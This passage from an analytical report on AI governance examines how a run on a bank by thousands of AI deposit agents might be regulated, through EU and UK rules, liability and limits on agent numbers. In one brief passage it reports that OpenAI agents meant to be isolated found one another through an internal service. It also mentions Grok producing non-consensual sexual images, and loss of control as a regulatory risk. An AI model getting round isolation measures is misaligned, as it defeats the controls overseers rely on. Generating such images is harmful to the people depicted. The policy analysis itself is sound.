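Resilience can encourage people to take more risks. For example, banks that expect to be able to borrow in an emergency may hold less cash. Resilience also works best when people can repair the damage. A central bank can replace missing cash, but nobody can make a leaked secret private again, and no recovery plan helps after an irreversible catastrophe.

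### How EU law defines systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", but the term has a narrower meaning there than in finance. The risk must be specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities", have a significant effect on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through products built on the model. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

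Hacker and colleagues considered several readings of "specific" and reluctantly concluded that a risk qualifies only if the most advanced models make it considerably greater. A risk that is equally large with older models does not count, however large it is. Deposit agents running on quite an old model could cause the bank run, so the bank run would fall outside the definition on this reading.

The definition also creates what Hacker and colleagues call a moving target. A model can stop being one of the most advanced because a rival releases a better one, even if every hospital that used the old model keeps using it. They accept that lawmakers may have good reasons to impose duties on only some developers, for example to spare small companies the expense. But they want the law to separate that choice from the question of which models can cause systemic harm.

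The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. It names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other risks, and should consider how far each one depends on a model's reach, how quickly it develops, whether its effects compound and how hard they are to reverse. A bank run fits this description well, so a developer could examine the risk of one, but it would have to identify that risk on its own and show that it was specific to advanced capabilities.

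The Act also requires developers of these models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Under the Code, they must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved, and a death within ten days. After the bank run, a developer might never learn that its model was involved, because its records would show customers moving their own money. No one would have to report a run that stopped after the bank had lost 4% of its deposits, although such a run would be a valuable warning.

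The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines, comes closer to a rule about diffusion. It imposes its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, regardless of how advanced their technology is. These services must assess risks from illegal content, as well as risks to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public health and children.

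The Digital Services Act would not help the bank, which is not an online platform. It matters more when a platform includes an AI model. The AI Act presumes that such a platform's assessment under the Digital Services Act also meets the AI Act's corresponding duties, unless the model creates significant systemic risks that the Digital Services Act does not cover. Hacker and colleagues point to Grok, xAI's chatbot, which produced sexual images of people without their consent on the social network X. The model made the images and the platform spread them, so separate assessments could each miss part of the danger. Hacker and colleagues want companies to assess the model and the platform together.

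### Rules in the United States and Britain

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, also focuses on dangerous capabilities. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. This definition would not cover a billion dollars lost through 3,000 legitimate withdrawals.

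Audit laws can have a similar gap. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. Twenty employers' tools could each pass while all of them rejected the same applicants, because nobody compares one employer's rejections with another's. An auditor could make that comparison only if employers shared records of individual applicants, which would create privacy risks.

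On 24 November 2026, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *Our approach to Agentic AI*, guidance that covers financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to Infosecurity Magazine, senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to understand the risks of the AI they are responsible for, even if another company supplies it. Firms must show that they can control those risks "in real time and in stress situations". They should consider whether to accept payments ordered by an agent and who would be liable for them. The FCA can fine firms that break existing rules and ban individuals from regulated work.

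A company can't avoid financial regulation just by calling itself a technology company. CNA's *AI agents could trigger financial regulation for tech firms, UK watchdog says* reported that the watchdog's guidance came shortly after Meta announced the British launch of Muse, a personal agent that can renew car insurance and buy things online. Muse had been downloaded more than 10 million times since September, so a fault in its default settings could affect many people at once.

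The guidance gives banks a reason to prepare for a run, but other legal duties complicate those preparations. British law requires a customer's explicit consent to start a payment. Payment Expert (2026) says this requirement was designed for people making deliberate decisions, and that it remains unclear how it applies to an agent with standing authority. The law firm Freshfields (2026) asks whether the FCA's Consumer Duty, which obliges firms to seek good outcomes for customers, could require banks to accommodate agents' payments. If so, a bank that slowed agents down to prevent a run might have to justify the delay to customers who wanted their money sooner.

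The FCA has also said that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500. A run that stopped at 4% might count as a near miss. Unlike most sectors, British finance already has a body that can consider such reports together, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. Business Quarter reports that the committee has examined what could happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information. Hospitals or schools that share a model have no obvious equivalent.

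### Liability when many parties each contribute a little

Lawsuits can encourage companies to prevent harm, but courts usually have to decide whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's action. In the bank run, the bank is $1.42 billion short after nine minutes. It would still fail if any one $1 million withdrawal were removed, so no single withdrawal passes this test.

A court could instead divide the damages among the agents' owners. If the failure cost other people $300 million, the owner of each of the 3,000 agents would owe $100,000, and suing them separately could use up much of that money. The owners would also argue that they did nothing wrong, since a business is entitled to withdraw its own deposits.

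Courts have sometimes divided liability among companies when nobody could prove which one had caused an injury. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman claimed that a drug her mother took in pregnancy had given her a tumour, but she couldn't identify the manufacturer. California's Supreme Court allowed her to seek damages from several makers in proportion to their market shares. That approach could help if many agents had the same defect and investigators couldn't tell which model each one used. It would not apply to the bank run, because no product was defective.

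Even one payment can involve many parties. Ashfords lists the AI provider, the company that runs the app, the digital wallet, the customer's bank, the merchant and outside data suppliers. Each may call itself a mere technical intermediary, so the customer may find that every contract assigns responsibility to somebody else. Under British law, a credit card company can share responsibility when a seller breaks its promises. But the consumer group Which? says that if a third-party agent makes the purchase, the card company may argue that the legal link to the seller is broken.

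Better contracts can solve much of the problem with a single payment, because the parties know about one another and can agree in advance who pays. The 3,000 businesses in the bank run have no contract with one another. A withdrawal fee might influence them more than the threat of a lawsuit, since nobody would have to prove who caused what. Some American money-market funds generally have to charge departing investors when more than 5% of the fund's assets leave in a day. If the bank charged 0.6% for a large immediate withdrawal, leaving for the better interest rate would cost a business $6,000 and earn it only $5,000 in the first year. But the fee would do little to deter businesses that feared losing most of their money, and they might leave early to avoid the fee.

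### Limiting the number of agents

Crawley and Tanaka want laboratories to slow the growth of models' capabilities and also to use population pacing to keep groups of agents below the estimated growth threshold. A laboratory can count the agents it runs, so it could apply this limit during its own research.

The limit on the number of agents would be hard to set, because plausible changes to a single input moved the threshold in the main example from about 80 agents to about 2,900. A low limit could therefore prevent useful work, such as OpenAI's run of about 10,000 agents on a mathematical problem, while a high one might offer no protection.

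Counting agents is also difficult. Crawley and Tanaka treat a controlling agent and the subagents it directs as one unit if they act as a single system. A company could then stay under a limit on the number of units by giving each one more subagents or computing power. The limit would have to cover the group's total work as well as the number of its members.

Restricting contact between agents might achieve more than restricting their number. In the main example, a connected population of 1,000 grows by about 2% per period. A laboratory could keep running all 1,000 agents but divide them into ten isolated groups of 100. Each group would then have a 15.6% chance of success at a joint attempt and would shrink by about 4% per period on average. But the isolation would have to hold, and OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents found one another through an internal service.

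A limit on all the agents in an economy would be much harder to justify or enforce. Regulators would have to decide who could have an agent, and the rules would miss agents running on private computers. Limits for particular institutions are more realistic. If the bank let agents make immediate withdrawals from only 1,500 accounts, it could pay all of them from its $1.5 billion in cash. Other customers could use agents that had to give three hours' notice. This would limit the bank's exposure to agents, however many there were in total.

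### Are these measures premature?

UK Finance (2025), which represents British banks and other financial firms, argued that regulators should not add rules on agents prematurely. It wanted them to consult the industry and concentrate on "specific points of genuine uncertainty". This worry is reasonable, because no central bank has reported a run caused by language-model agents, and a detailed rule written now might protect against the wrong failure while making useful agents more expensive.

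Some officials are also cautious about new rules. According to Legal 500, Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Financial Policy Committee, argued in November that delegating decisions to others is an old practice with familiar risks, and did not call for new regulations. The FCA's *The Mills Review* warned against rushing to write rules but called for faster work on the foundations of safe adoption, noting that developers had released more than 20 frontier models since the review began in late 2025.

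Goemans and colleagues reply that waiting until model-level governance has clearly failed would leave society unprepared. The strength of this reply depends on how long preparation takes. If 3% of business accounts use deposit agents now and the share doubles every year, it will reach the 30% in the example in a little over three years. Agreeing on a standard for identifying agents and persuading banks to adopt it could easily take that long.

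The case for acting early is strongest for measures that are cheap and useful even if the failure they guard against never happens, such as near-miss reports, arrangements for emergency borrowing and a common way to identify agents. Many companies already say they need clearer standards, so providing them would meet a demand from industry as well as address a safety concern. Licences for developers and limits on the number of agents cost more and depend more on knowing the size of the risk, so there is a better case for waiting on those measures.

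Critics also say that so many kinds of governance would fragment the rules, and there is some evidence for this in Britain. A paper by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of four regulators, found that agents can fall under laws on data protection, competition, finance and online safety at the same time and expose gaps between them, according to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*. The four regulators issued a joint statement on personal agents in October 2026 and said they were working with the government to identify the gaps. Joint guidance would reduce duplicated work, but a company might still have to satisfy all four regulators.

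A more fundamental objection is that the model is still the best point of control. Only a few developers make the leading models, and one change to a model can reach every product built on it. A developer could, for example, train its model to spread large withdrawals over an afternoon. If most deposit agents used that model, the change might prevent the run more cheaply than new rules for hundreds of banks and software companies.

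But the developer would be training the model to make some customers wait when they might do better by leaving at once. Those customers could switch to another model or change their agents' instructions. The developer also can't give the bank more cash or an emergency loan. Changing the model helps most when its behaviour is at fault, and in the bank run much of the problem is how quickly the bank can pay.
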